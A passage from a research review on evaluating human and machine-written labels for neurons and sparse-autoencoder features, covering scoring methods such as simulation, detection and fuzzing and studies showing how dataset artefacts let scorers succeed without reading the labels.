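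Hernandez and colleagues regarded the comparison with human descriptions as a sanity check, and also tested whether the labels were useful. They trained a classifier on images from ten classes, with the correct class name written in a corner of half the images. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test images with randomly chosen class names in the corner, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Removing 13 of these 300 units raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, or by 3.1 points when the researchers decided how many to remove without using the misleading images. When they applied the same procedure to all units, accuracy rose by less than one point. This is better evidence for the labels than any BERTScore, although it covers only one kind of label in one network.

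### One neuron, four corpora

All these annotators saw inputs from a single collection. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how much a human label depends on the choice of collection. They ran BERT on about 625,000 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, Wikipedia itself, and novels. They examined the 768 neurons of the final layer at the special token that BERT adds to the start of each sentence.

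On Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, they were historical statements that began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In the novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Annotators who each saw only one of these corpora would have labelled the neuron confidently but differently, because each label would describe what the most activating sentences in that corpus had in common.

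Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked their own tendency to find patterns. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether a set contained the top sentences of a neuron, the top sentences of a random direction, or sentences drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
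| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators rarely found patterns in random sentences, so they were not inventing most of the patterns they reported. But random directions had patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of BERT. In Network Dissection, by contrast, random directions matched far fewer concepts than neurons did. The two studies used different networks and also different tests, since the BERT annotators could name any property that a few of ten sentences shared.

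Bolukbasi and colleagues give a mainly geometric explanation. BERT gives similar sentences similar activation vectors, so the sentences that lie farthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours and to resemble one another. The four corpora also occupy different regions of the activation space, so the kind of sentence that lies farthest out differs between corpora. On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the corpora.

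Some directions did have a more stable meaning. For each pair of a neuron and one of 915 common words, the researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by the neuron's activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of pairs in a single corpus, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four corpora, compared with almost none expected by chance.

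The six annotators also varied in how many patterns they found, from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people judge each set, which reduces the influence of any one annotator. A second annotator does not correct for the choice of corpus, however, because people who see the same ten sentences can agree perfectly on a label that fails on another dataset. The researchers therefore recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

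### Several labels for one unit

A single label can't fully describe a neuron that responds to several things. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) give each unit five labels in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. They collect 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the unit's activations, group them into five clusters with similar content, and have a language model label each cluster. A neuron in GPT-2 XL that earlier work had called possibly monosemantic received labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. Since every unit gets five labels, they also measure how similar the labels are, and rate units with less similar labels as more polysemantic.

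To check this measure, one of the paper's authors rated how polysemantic each of six sets of five clusters was on an 11-point scale, without seeing the model's labels. The ratings correlated strongly with the automatic measure. Hiding the labels was important because a reader who has seen five different labels will tend to see five different themes in the texts. Still, six ratings are too few to show how often the measure would fail, and agreement between raters can't be measured with only one rater.

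The researchers also ran a larger, automated check in which they gave units the labels of other units. They scored a label by how often texts written to fit it activated the unit more than ordinary texts did, where 0.5 is chance. With other units' labels, the average score fell from 0.65 to 0.52. The score for the best of a unit's five labels fell from 0.85 to 0.65, so the best of five usually scores above chance even when the labels were written for other units.

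### Checking labels on more than the top activations

PRISM's texts still come from the top 1% of activations, and most studies with human raters select even more narrowly, so they measure only recall. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), also known as *Beyond Top Activations*, makes a fuller test possible. Raters see a label and 15 images and select the images in which the concept is present. Their answers supply the vector c for a correlation over all inputs.

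Having three people judge every image in the probe dataset would be too expensive, at about $600 per label. Judging a small random sample doesn't work either, because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, more than nine in ten random samples of 90 images will not contain it.

Oikarinen and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of ratings needed. The correlation is an average over images, and a few images contribute most of it, mainly those that activate the unit strongly and show the concept. The researchers used SigLIP to guess which images show the concept, and drew images with large expected contributions more often. To correct the bias from this uneven sampling, they weighted each drawn image by p/q, where p is its probability under uniform sampling and q is the probability they used. This reached the same accuracy with about one thirtieth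 of the ratings.

Rater error was the other problem. On unambiguous concepts such as "lizard", individual workers disagreed with the dataset's own labels 13% of the time. When a concept is rare, this error rate produces more false positives than true positives. The researchers therefore replaced majority voting with Bayes' rule, which combines the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1% and a 13% error rate, one "yes" rating raises the probability to about 6%, and two raise it to about 31%. A majority vote would have treated the concept as certainly present in both cases. A second version used SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior, which cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of five.

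Together, the two methods lowered the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720. The study covered five labelling methods and 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. Two raters assessed each of 90 images per label. The table gives the average correlation between labels and activations.

| Labelling method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, fixed prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
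|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The method normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but here it could use only one. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute its success to fitting the whole range of activations. They say that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which rely on large language models, concentrate on the strongest activations and often give labels that are too specific.

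Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to choose its labels, so the columns with the SigLIP prior may favour it. It still led with the fixed prior, although on ResNet-50 its lead over Describe-and-Dissect was barely larger than the statistical uncertainty. Even the winning labels had low correlations, partly because of rater error, but a correlation of 0.2 also means that a one-concept label leaves most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained. Crowd workers may favour simple labels over labels that require expert knowledge, such as the name of a rare species.

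MILAN was not among the final five methods. In a preliminary round that used SigLIP's predictions instead of human ratings, its labels for ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.09, below Network Dissection's 0.12. Hernandez and colleagues had found that MILAN did better than Network Dissection when they compared both with human descriptions. The networks were different, but a likely reason for the disagreement is that MILAN was trained on descriptions by people who had seen only each unit's top 15 images, so its labels can match those descriptions well but describe the rest of the unit's activations badly.

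### Human labels and a simulator's score

Researchers also use human labels as a baseline for automatic ones. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce (2024) automatically labelled all 458,752 neurons in the feed-forward layers of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and compared these labels with human labels for 100 random neurons. A simulator used each label to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Most of the test texts activated the neuron strongly, and a few were chosen at random.

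The automatic labels averaged 0.61 and the human labels 0.55. The automatic label scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. Choi and colleagues had fine-tuned this simulator on labels from a similar automatic explainer, which could have made it better at interpreting machine-written labels, so they repeated the test with a larger model without that fine-tuning. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic labels and 0.34 for the human labels, and the automatic label scored higher for 65 neurons.

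The human labels in this comparison came from one person, so the explainer's higher scores don't show that it understands neurons better than people in general do. Four experts each labelled several neurons, and the one whose labels consistently scored highest, a co-author of the study, then labelled all 100. This annotator could see the simulator's score and revise a label to improve it, and tried about three labels per neuron in under four minutes. The automatic system tried 25 and kept the best. Choi and colleagues show that the best score rises with the number of attempts, so some of the gap comes from the system's extra attempts rather than a better understanding of the neurons.

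The human labels are therefore not independent evidence about the neurons either, because their author wrote them for the simulator. They show roughly what score an expert can reach in a few minutes, but not whether a high score means a correct label. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned simulator may learn associations between wording and activations that make no sense to people, and so give higher scores to labels that people find less informative.

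One of their examples suggests how much wording affects the score. For a neuron that responds to reinforcement learning, the automatic label, "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning" followed by three sample terms, scored 0.83, while the human label, "Terms related to reinforcement learning" followed by a longer list, scored 0.74. Most readers would say the two labels name the same concept, yet their scores differ by 0.09, more than the average gap between automatic and human labels.

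## Labels written by language models for neurons and SAE features

Language models wrote all the labels in the largest collections of pairs. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. OpenAI published all of the labels. The news site The Decoder gives "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment" as an example.

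Each label's score is the correlation between the neuron's real activations and the activations that GPT-4 predicted from the label. Feldhus and Kopf count about 1,000 neurons whose labels score 0.8 or more, and others have counted 1,700. Both counts are less than 1% of the neurons. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's labels were worse than human ones.

### From corpus to label

Most later collections cover SAE features. Many are on Neuronpedia, a public website where users can look up a feature, read its label and see the texts that activate it. The labels come from several models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite. Paulo and colleagues published the code for their pipeline and, together with Neuronpedia, released labels for several SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

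The pipeline labels features from their activations on a corpus, so the choice of corpus affects which features can get a label. In an SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never activated on the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, compared with 1% on a corpus closer to the SAE's training data.

A label also depends on whether the explainer sees only the most strongly activating excerpts or a sample from the whole range of activations. Sampling the whole range gave higher scores on average, but not for every feature. For one feature, the strongest excerpts led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, which let a scorer pick out activating texts with 74% accuracy. Excerpts from the whole range led to a broader label that also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and accuracy rose to 93%. For another feature, the strongest excerpts clearly concerned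 food and led to a label with 89% accuracy, while the wider sample produced a vague label about prepositions and articles that did little better than chance.

The explainer's prompt marks the activating tokens in each excerpt and lists their activations. In one sample prompt, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

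### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Researchers commonly test a label in three ways. Suppose the label is "the tight end position in American football" and one test text mentions "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski".

- In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's activation on every token. Here it should give high numbers to "tight" and "end" and zero to the other tokens. Bills and colleagues used this test.
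- In detection, the scorer reads whole texts and decides which of them activate the feature. It should accept the text about Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marks fit the label. It should accept the text if "tight end" is marked, but reject a text about football coaches in which "about" and "men" are marked.

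Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing as cheaper alternatives to simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, they estimate that testing labels for 100,000 features costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

The three tests can give the same label different scores. A label about verbs that link a subject to further information scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised a marked "is" as such a verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, because these verbs occur in most texts and the label doesn't specify the contexts in which the feature activates. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to guess which part of the address activates the feature. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

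Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well labels fitted activating texts. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

A score also depends on which texts the scorer sees. Simulation normally uses top-and-random sampling, which mixes the texts that activate the unit most with texts drawn at random. For OpenAI's neurons there were five of each. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how a bad label can pass this test. Imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top texts all contain "2000", so the label fits them. The error shows up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share p of the corpus does, the probability of this is

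1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

For p = 0.001, that is about 0.5%. The label will almost always get a perfect score, even if the neuron is inactive on half of the inputs the label covers. Test texts can also contain cues that let a scorer succeed without using the label.

### High-scoring labels on new sentences

The OpenAI labels most likely to be usable as an answer key should be those with scores of 0.8 or more. Huang and colleagues tested a random 300 of these. To get inputs that fit a label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 matching words or phrases and write a sentence containing each. To find inputs that the label might have missed, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered it. They checked the sentences by hand and removed the faulty ones, less than 5% of the total.

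On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the inputs that fitted their labels (precision), and the labels covered 50% of the inputs that activated the neurons (recall). The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 when Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons. The labels still had many errors. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns activated on "themselves" but not on "herself". Within this group, F1 correlated at −0.1 with OpenAI's score, so choosing the labels with the highest scores would not have improved F1.

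Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI's score mostly reflects strong activations. Weak activations that the label wasn't meant to cover may explain part of the low recall, but they can't explain the low precision. With a higher threshold, even fewer of the inputs that match the label would have counted as activating.

Label similarity was also a poor guide to which neurons represent a concept. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect each label's concept from the activations of 16 neurons. It reached an F1 of 0.73 using the neurons with the most similar labels and 0.69 using random neurons.

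Labels for SAE features have errors of the same kind. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined features of Llama 3.1 8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. One feature labelled "references to coffee" activates on the token "coff", and so also on "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". Another, labelled as responding to hazards and influential experiences, activates on the word "exposure", including in texts about photography. A third, with a label about climate change, activates on more than 96% of tokens.

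Ronge and colleagues also tested whether labels can distinguish related features. They used five features from one layer with labels about coffee, cafés or drinks. For each label, they chose ten words or phrases that fit it, such as "WiFi" for the café culture label, and compared the activations of all five features on them. The feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five labels.

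These examples don't show how common such errors are, because Ronge and colleagues did not draw a representative sample. They also found features that matched their labels well, including one for expressions of regret and sadness. They argue that a method for safety-critical use should not have failures that are so easy to find. For a benchmark, which can tolerate some errors, the error rate matters more.

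### The same sentence in another language or script

As with BERT's neurons, a label can fit the texts it was based on but fail on others. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian has both a Latin and a Cyrillic script, and a program can convert one into the other without loss, so the script can be changed while the language, wording and meaning stay fixed. Each sentence also had a paraphrase, which native speakers checked and corrected.

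Karne selected Gemma 3 27B features that activated on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content rather than surface form. A feature that tracks content should also activate on other versions of the sentence, and the table shows how often the selected features did not.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
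|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The gaps between English and Serbian and between the two Serbian scripts both grow with depth. Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text that were most common in training, and Serbian in Cyrillic script is probably the rarest of the four. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" activated on the other three versions of a sentence about a Polish skier but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version.

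The difference between English and Serbian is probably somewhat overstated. Karne selected features that were active on the English and Russian sentences, which favours those languages but does not favour either Serbian script over the other. Karne also recorded activations only at the last token, so a feature that was active only earlier in a Serbian sentence would count as a miss.

The misses seem to come from the features rather than from poorly chosen labels. Labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini gave almost the same results, as did adding back the features whose labels described surface form. In a manual check of features with misses, the labels mostly fitted the strongest activating texts, so they were incomplete rather than wrong. But in a benchmark that treats "Olympic athletes" as the full answer, the more accurate label "Olympic athletes, but less reliably in Serbian" would score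 no higher.

### Labels that miss the effect on the output

All these tests compare a label with the inputs that activate a unit. Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons affect the model's output in the way their labels suggest. If a neuron represents years, for example, it should affect how the model completes "The year after 2000 is". The researchers ran the model on one year, copied the neuron's activation into a run on a different year, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons had the effects their labels suggested. The labels may still describe the inputs accurately. Huang and colleagues think it likely that a concept is spread over many neurons, in which case changing one of them would have little effect.

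In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) based labels on how features affect the model's output. One of their methods multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest and lowest scores are the ones the feature most promotes and suppresses, and an explainer model writes a label from them. A second method amplifies the feature while the model runs and records which tokens' scores change most.

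The researchers compared these labels with ordinary ones in two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not, and the label passed if the feature's mean activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, they amplified the feature, and separately two random features, while the model continued prompts such as "I think". A judge model picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

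Labels written from activating inputs usually did better on the input test, and labels written from outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Labels that combined both kinds of information generally did best on both tests. Even the best labels passed the output test only about 66% of the time for SAE features of the model's main activation vector, and 45% to 50% of the time for features and neurons in its feed-forward layers.

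For one feature, the activating texts concern business and competition, while the output tokens concern war. Together they suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business contexts, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", so a label based on only the texts or only the tokens would be incomplete.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared input and output labels by hand for 100 features where both labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%. In the rest, either the labels complemented each other or the output label was more general. For the 13%, the output label would count as wrong if a dataset contained only the input label, although both had passed the same tests.

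### Using the labels to train and test another describer

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, used Neuronpedia's labels to train a language model to label an SAE feature from its direction alone. They add the direction to the model's activations while it processes a fixed prompt, and the model completes the sentence "The target concept is:". Once trained, the model needs no corpus or activating examples. The reference labels used to test it also come from Neuronpedia.

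Before training, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from one SAE of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them (77.5%), the texts that most activated the feature had no clear common pattern. Of the other 45, 23 (11.5% of the sample) had accurate labels and 22 did not.

If those 45 Neuronpedia labels were used as an answer key, a describer that labelled every feature correctly would score about 51%, while one that reproduced every label, including the errors, would score 100%. Training a describer on such labels encourages it to reproduce their errors, and testing it on labels from the same source gives it a higher score for doing so.

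Meng and colleagues reduced this problem by filtering the labels. They gave a Qwen model each feature's label and up to 12 of its most activating excerpts. The model rated the consistency of the pattern and the specificity of the label from 1 to 5, and marked which excerpts fitted. Features that passed went through a stricter second round. Features qualified for training only if both ratings were at least 4 and the label fitted at least 87.5% of the excerpts. Two of the three test sets required both ratings to be 5. Meng and colleagues inspected 50 of the remaining pairs and found them generally sound.

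The filter removes many bad labels, but it uses only strongly activating excerpts, so it cannot detect when a feature is inactive on other texts that fit the label. For example, the "days of the week" neuron was inactive on "Thursday".

Filtering also changes which features the test covers. For the SAE that Meng and colleagues had inspected by hand, fewer than 24,000 training pairs remained after they set aside 2,200 for testing, so filtering kept at most a tenth of its 262,000 features. The features that were kept have one clear meaning that is easy to put into words, and more of them come from the start of the dictionary, which these SAEs prioritize in training. The results therefore provide little evidence about features without a clear pattern, which were the majority in the sample of 200.

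The best version of the describer matched the reference label for 52.3% of features that met the training standard. Among features that met the stricter standard, it matched for 56.1% of those from the whole dictionary and 80.5% of those from its start, so the match rate depends heavily on where in the dictionary the features come from.

The Qwen model that filtered the labels also judged agreement, and its instructions were lenient. It accepted a label that was broader or narrower than the reference, so "animal" would agree with "pet". Some of the describer's labels may have been better than the reference labels they differed from. For example, one feature's strongest activations are consistently on the word "forever". The describer labeled it "forever", while Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states".

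The agreement is still evidence that the describer gets information from the directions. The describer had not seen the test features in training and received no texts about them. Without training, the same model agreed with the references less than 3% of the time. Adding the direction at a twentieth of its usual strength cut agreement from 52.3% to 18.9%. Meng and colleagues say that the references are not established ground truth and that agreement does not show that a label is correct.

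### Where imperfect labels are still useful

The main advantages of machine-written labels are cost and coverage. A label costs a small fraction of a cent, and any unit that activates on the corpus can have one. Activating texts can sometimes be written for features that have none in the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that Neuronpedia listed as never activating and wrote prompts based on their output tokens and labels. The prompts activated 62% of these features in the main activation vector, but only 9% of those in feed-forward layers.

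Researchers can also use the labels to search for features. Ronge and colleagues found their coffee features this way, and one of the features behaved as expected. It activated on texts about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. A wrong label in such a search wastes only the time needed to check it.

Comparisons between describers can also be correct when many labels are wrong. Suppose that half of the labels in an answer key are right, that one describer is right about 60% of units and another about 40%, and that their errors are unrelated to those in the key. Ignoring accidental matches, the describers will agree with the key on about 30% and 20% of units. Both figures understate the describers' accuracy, but the better describer still scores higher. The ranking is no longer reliable if one of the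 describers shares the key's errors, for example because it was trained on labels from the same explainer.

Paulo and colleagues used average scores in a similar way to compare SAEs, without treating any label as correct. Labels for a trained SAE had a median detection score of 0.74, compared with 0.54 for an SAE with random weights and 0.51 for labels assigned at random. SAE features also scored much higher than neurons. Errors in individual labels matter little when differences are this large, but they matter more when comparing two trained SAEs of similar quality.

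## How test examples let a scorer succeed without reading the label

A score is evidence about a label only if the scorer needed the label to achieve that score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) checked whether this holds for public scoring data. The program that builds the test items decides where to cut each text, which tokens to mark and which texts to include, and it often makes these choices differently for activating and non-activating texts. A scorer could then use these differences to tell the texts apart and ignore the label.

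To measure how well a scorer could do without the label, Chen scored the items with explanation-free rules ("explanation" is another word for label). These rules use only the positions of the tokens, the marks, and which text each token belongs to, not the label or the words. Three of the four public pipelines Chen examined had a cue that such a rule could use. The exception was SAEBench, a collection of SAE benchmarks that uses detection and so shows the scorer no marks.

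### Counting the marks

The main data are fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, in which language models judged labels for SAE features of GPT-2 small. Chen took 1,001 runs covering 500 random features. Each run has 25 short texts, 20 that activate the feature and 5 that do not. A scorer that always said yes would be right 80% of the time, so Chen used balanced accuracy, which gives it only 0.5:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating texts accepted + share of non-activating texts rejected)

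In an activating text, the program marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest activation in that text. A non-activating text has no activations, so the program marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in the run's activating texts, rounded up. This average counts every token with an activation above zero, including those below the 30% threshold, so the fixed number tends to be too high. Non-activating texts had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for activating texts.

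In the run for feature 24047, for example, every activating text has one mark and every non-activating text has two. To use invented figures, an activating text might have activations of 10 and 2 on two tokens and zero on the rest. Both tokens are active, but only the first reaches the threshold of 3, which is 30% of the maximum, so the program marks one token. If the run's average number of active tokens is above 1 and at most 2, n is 2, so the program marks two tokens in each non-activating text.

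The count rule accepts a text if its number of marks differs from n. This text has one mark, so the rule correctly accepts it. It accepts the other 19 activating texts for the same reason and rejects the five texts with two marks. Its balanced accuracy is ½ × (20/20 + 5/5) = 1, and it would still be 1 if someone replaced the feature's label with one about tax law.

Over all 1,001 runs, the count rule scored 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. On 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B, the count rule scored 0.981 and the language models scored 0.794.

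The count rule has an unfair advantage because it uses n, which the scorers are not given. Chen therefore tried rules that don't use n. One accepts any text with fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the run, and scored 0.905 on the GPT-2 runs. Another accepts any text whose marks form one unbroken span, and scored 0.924. Chen thought of both after seeing the data, then tested them unchanged on 500 new features, where they scored 0.902 and 0.913, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On the Gemma runs, neither rule was clearly better than the models.

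Neuronpedia stores the scorers' verdicts but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks by rerunning the scoring code. The rerun reproduced the item order in all 2,030 stored runs in the study. That order depends on n and the random seed, so the rebuilt marks are very probably right, although the exact version of the code Neuronpedia used is unknown.

The newer code of Paulo and colleagues has a similar flaw. In the items Chen built using its rules, every non-activating text has a mark on the 25th of its 32 tokens, while only 4.3% of activating texts do. A scorer that rejects every text with a mark there has a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

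### The position of the peak

Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 texts to 17 tokens centred on the strongest activation, and 91.3% of the activating texts peak on the ninth token. In fuzzing, a rule that accepts a text if its ninth token is marked scored 0.979. This score is partly due to the random seed, because the program restarts its random-number generator from the same seed each time, and the positions it then draws to mark in non-activating texts almost never include the ninth. With freshly drawn positions, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models' 0.838.

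The position cue also affects simulation scores, which are correlations. One simple rule predicts 1 for the ninth token of every text and 0 for all other tokens. Its correlation would be 0.89 for a feature that activated equally strongly on the ninth token of all 20 activating texts and nowhere else. The rule would be wrong only about the ninth tokens of the five non-activating texts. Real features vary in strength and often activate on neighbouring tokens too, but the rule's correlation still averaged 0.732.

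Two scorers that did read the labels scored lower than the ninth-token rule. On the texts of 49 features, the rule reached about 0.72, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.386 and Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of writing text, averaged 0.478.

A scorer trained on such texts could learn to rely on them instead of the label. Chen trained a small language model on labels and texts for 360 features to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on 100 new features. The same model trained with blank labels scored 0.438, or 83% as much. The model with blank labels still received the texts, so it may have learned which words tend to activate features as well as where in a text the activation usually peaks.

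### The order of the texts

In the published files of OpenAI's top-and-random test sets for GPT-2 XL neurons, each neuron's five most activating texts come first. Chen tested a rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 for every other token. Across 400 neurons, the rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels.

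GPT-4 had no access to the order of the files, so it cannot have used this cue. The comparison is still informative because the rule uses no information about which tokens within a text activate the neuron. A scorer can therefore get a respectable correlation just by recognising which texts activate the neuron strongly.

The correlation over all tokens is the sum of a part earned within texts and a part earned between them:

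r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w measures how well the predictions follow the variation in activation within each text, and r_b measures how well the average prediction for each text follows its average activation. η² is the share of the variance in the real activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. If a scorer gives all the tokens in each text the same prediction, η̂ is 1 and the first part is zero. The rest is at most η, which averaged 0.288 for these neurons.

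A label can deserve some credit for distinguishing between texts. For example, "American football" can correctly identify the top texts of a feature that activates on "tight end". But the single correlation does not show whether the label also identifies the right tokens. When Jev scored the same neurons from GPT-4's labels, it averaged 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4, and 0.027 of that lead came from differences between texts.

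### Matched marks and random offsets

There is a limit to what any rule can achieve from the marks alone. Suppose a rule accepts a text whenever its marks have some property A, such as "there is exactly one". Let P₊(A) be the share of activating texts with that property and P₋(A) the share of non-activating texts with it. Then

balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + P₊(A) − P₋(A)) ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference that any property can produce. If 70% of activating texts have one mark and 30% have two, while all non-activating texts have two, then TV is 0.7 for the number of marks, and no rule that only counts marks can exceed 0.85. If the marks have the same distribution in both groups, the difference is zero for every property. All rules that read only the marks then score 0.5.

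A dataset maker can arrange this by giving each non-activating text the marks of an activating text of the same length. When Chen did this for the 500 GPT-2 features, the count rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499 and the ninth-token rule's score fell from 0.979 to 0.494.

Chen then ran Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two main original scorers, on both versions of the items. Its balanced accuracy changed by −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.003. Llama evidently had not relied on the mark cues, even though they would have been enough for a nearly perfect score. The other main scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is no longer available. Its replacement, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.028 higher without the cues, but the program could not read a quarter of its responses.

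To remove the position cue, Chen cut new texts of 64 tokens in which the peak activation could fall anywhere. On these texts, a rule that always predicts the centre token had a correlation of 0.003 with the real activations. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 when it was given the right labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled among the features. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Both models were therefore using the labels, at least on these texts.

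Chen recommends four checks for benchmarks:

1. Report the score of the best explanation-free rule next to every scorer's result.
2. Cut texts at random offsets, and include the special token that normally marks the beginning of a sequence when computing activations.
3. Draw the marks of non-activating texts from the same distribution as those of activating texts.
4. For simulation, report separately the part of the score earned within texts.

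Without the special token used in the second check, GPT-2 gives the first ordinary token an enormous activation vector. That token then accounted for a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation, and the recomputed activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when the special token was included.

The shuffled-label control is in addition to these four. Chen counts a score as evidence about a label only if the scorer beats the best explanation-free rule when given the right label and fails to beat it when given another feature's label. The control is needed because matching the marks does not remove cues in the words. The scorer sees five texts at a time, and if the same word is marked in four of them, it might guess that the fifth is the odd one out.

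### Whether the cues changed any results

The cues could have let scorers succeed without the labels, but their presence doesn't show that any scorer used them. Chen looked for signs of this in the stored verdicts. Within the same run, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the ninth token was unmarked than when it was marked. For Llama 3.1 70B the difference was 4 points, which could be chance. Gemini's gap may have arisen because texts with an off-centre peak are harder to judge, although Llama would then be expected to have more trouble with them too. Neither model seemed to be counting marks.

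Chen also did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. Jev scored 49 features on both the centred texts and texts cut at random offsets, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. Jev's scores on the centred texts had a correlation of 0.51 with the centre-token rule's scores. By a criterion fixed in advance, these results were not enough to show that the position cue had reordered the features.

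The test may have been too weak to find a reordering. Chen planted an artificial cue by repeating the peak token in the middle of a text. This raised Jev's scores but hardly changed the ranking, so it is still unknown whether the test could detect a reordering if there were one. Jev scored lower on the texts cut at random offsets than on the centred ones, but a follow-up experiment traced the gap to the greater length of the randomly cut texts, not to the position of the peak.

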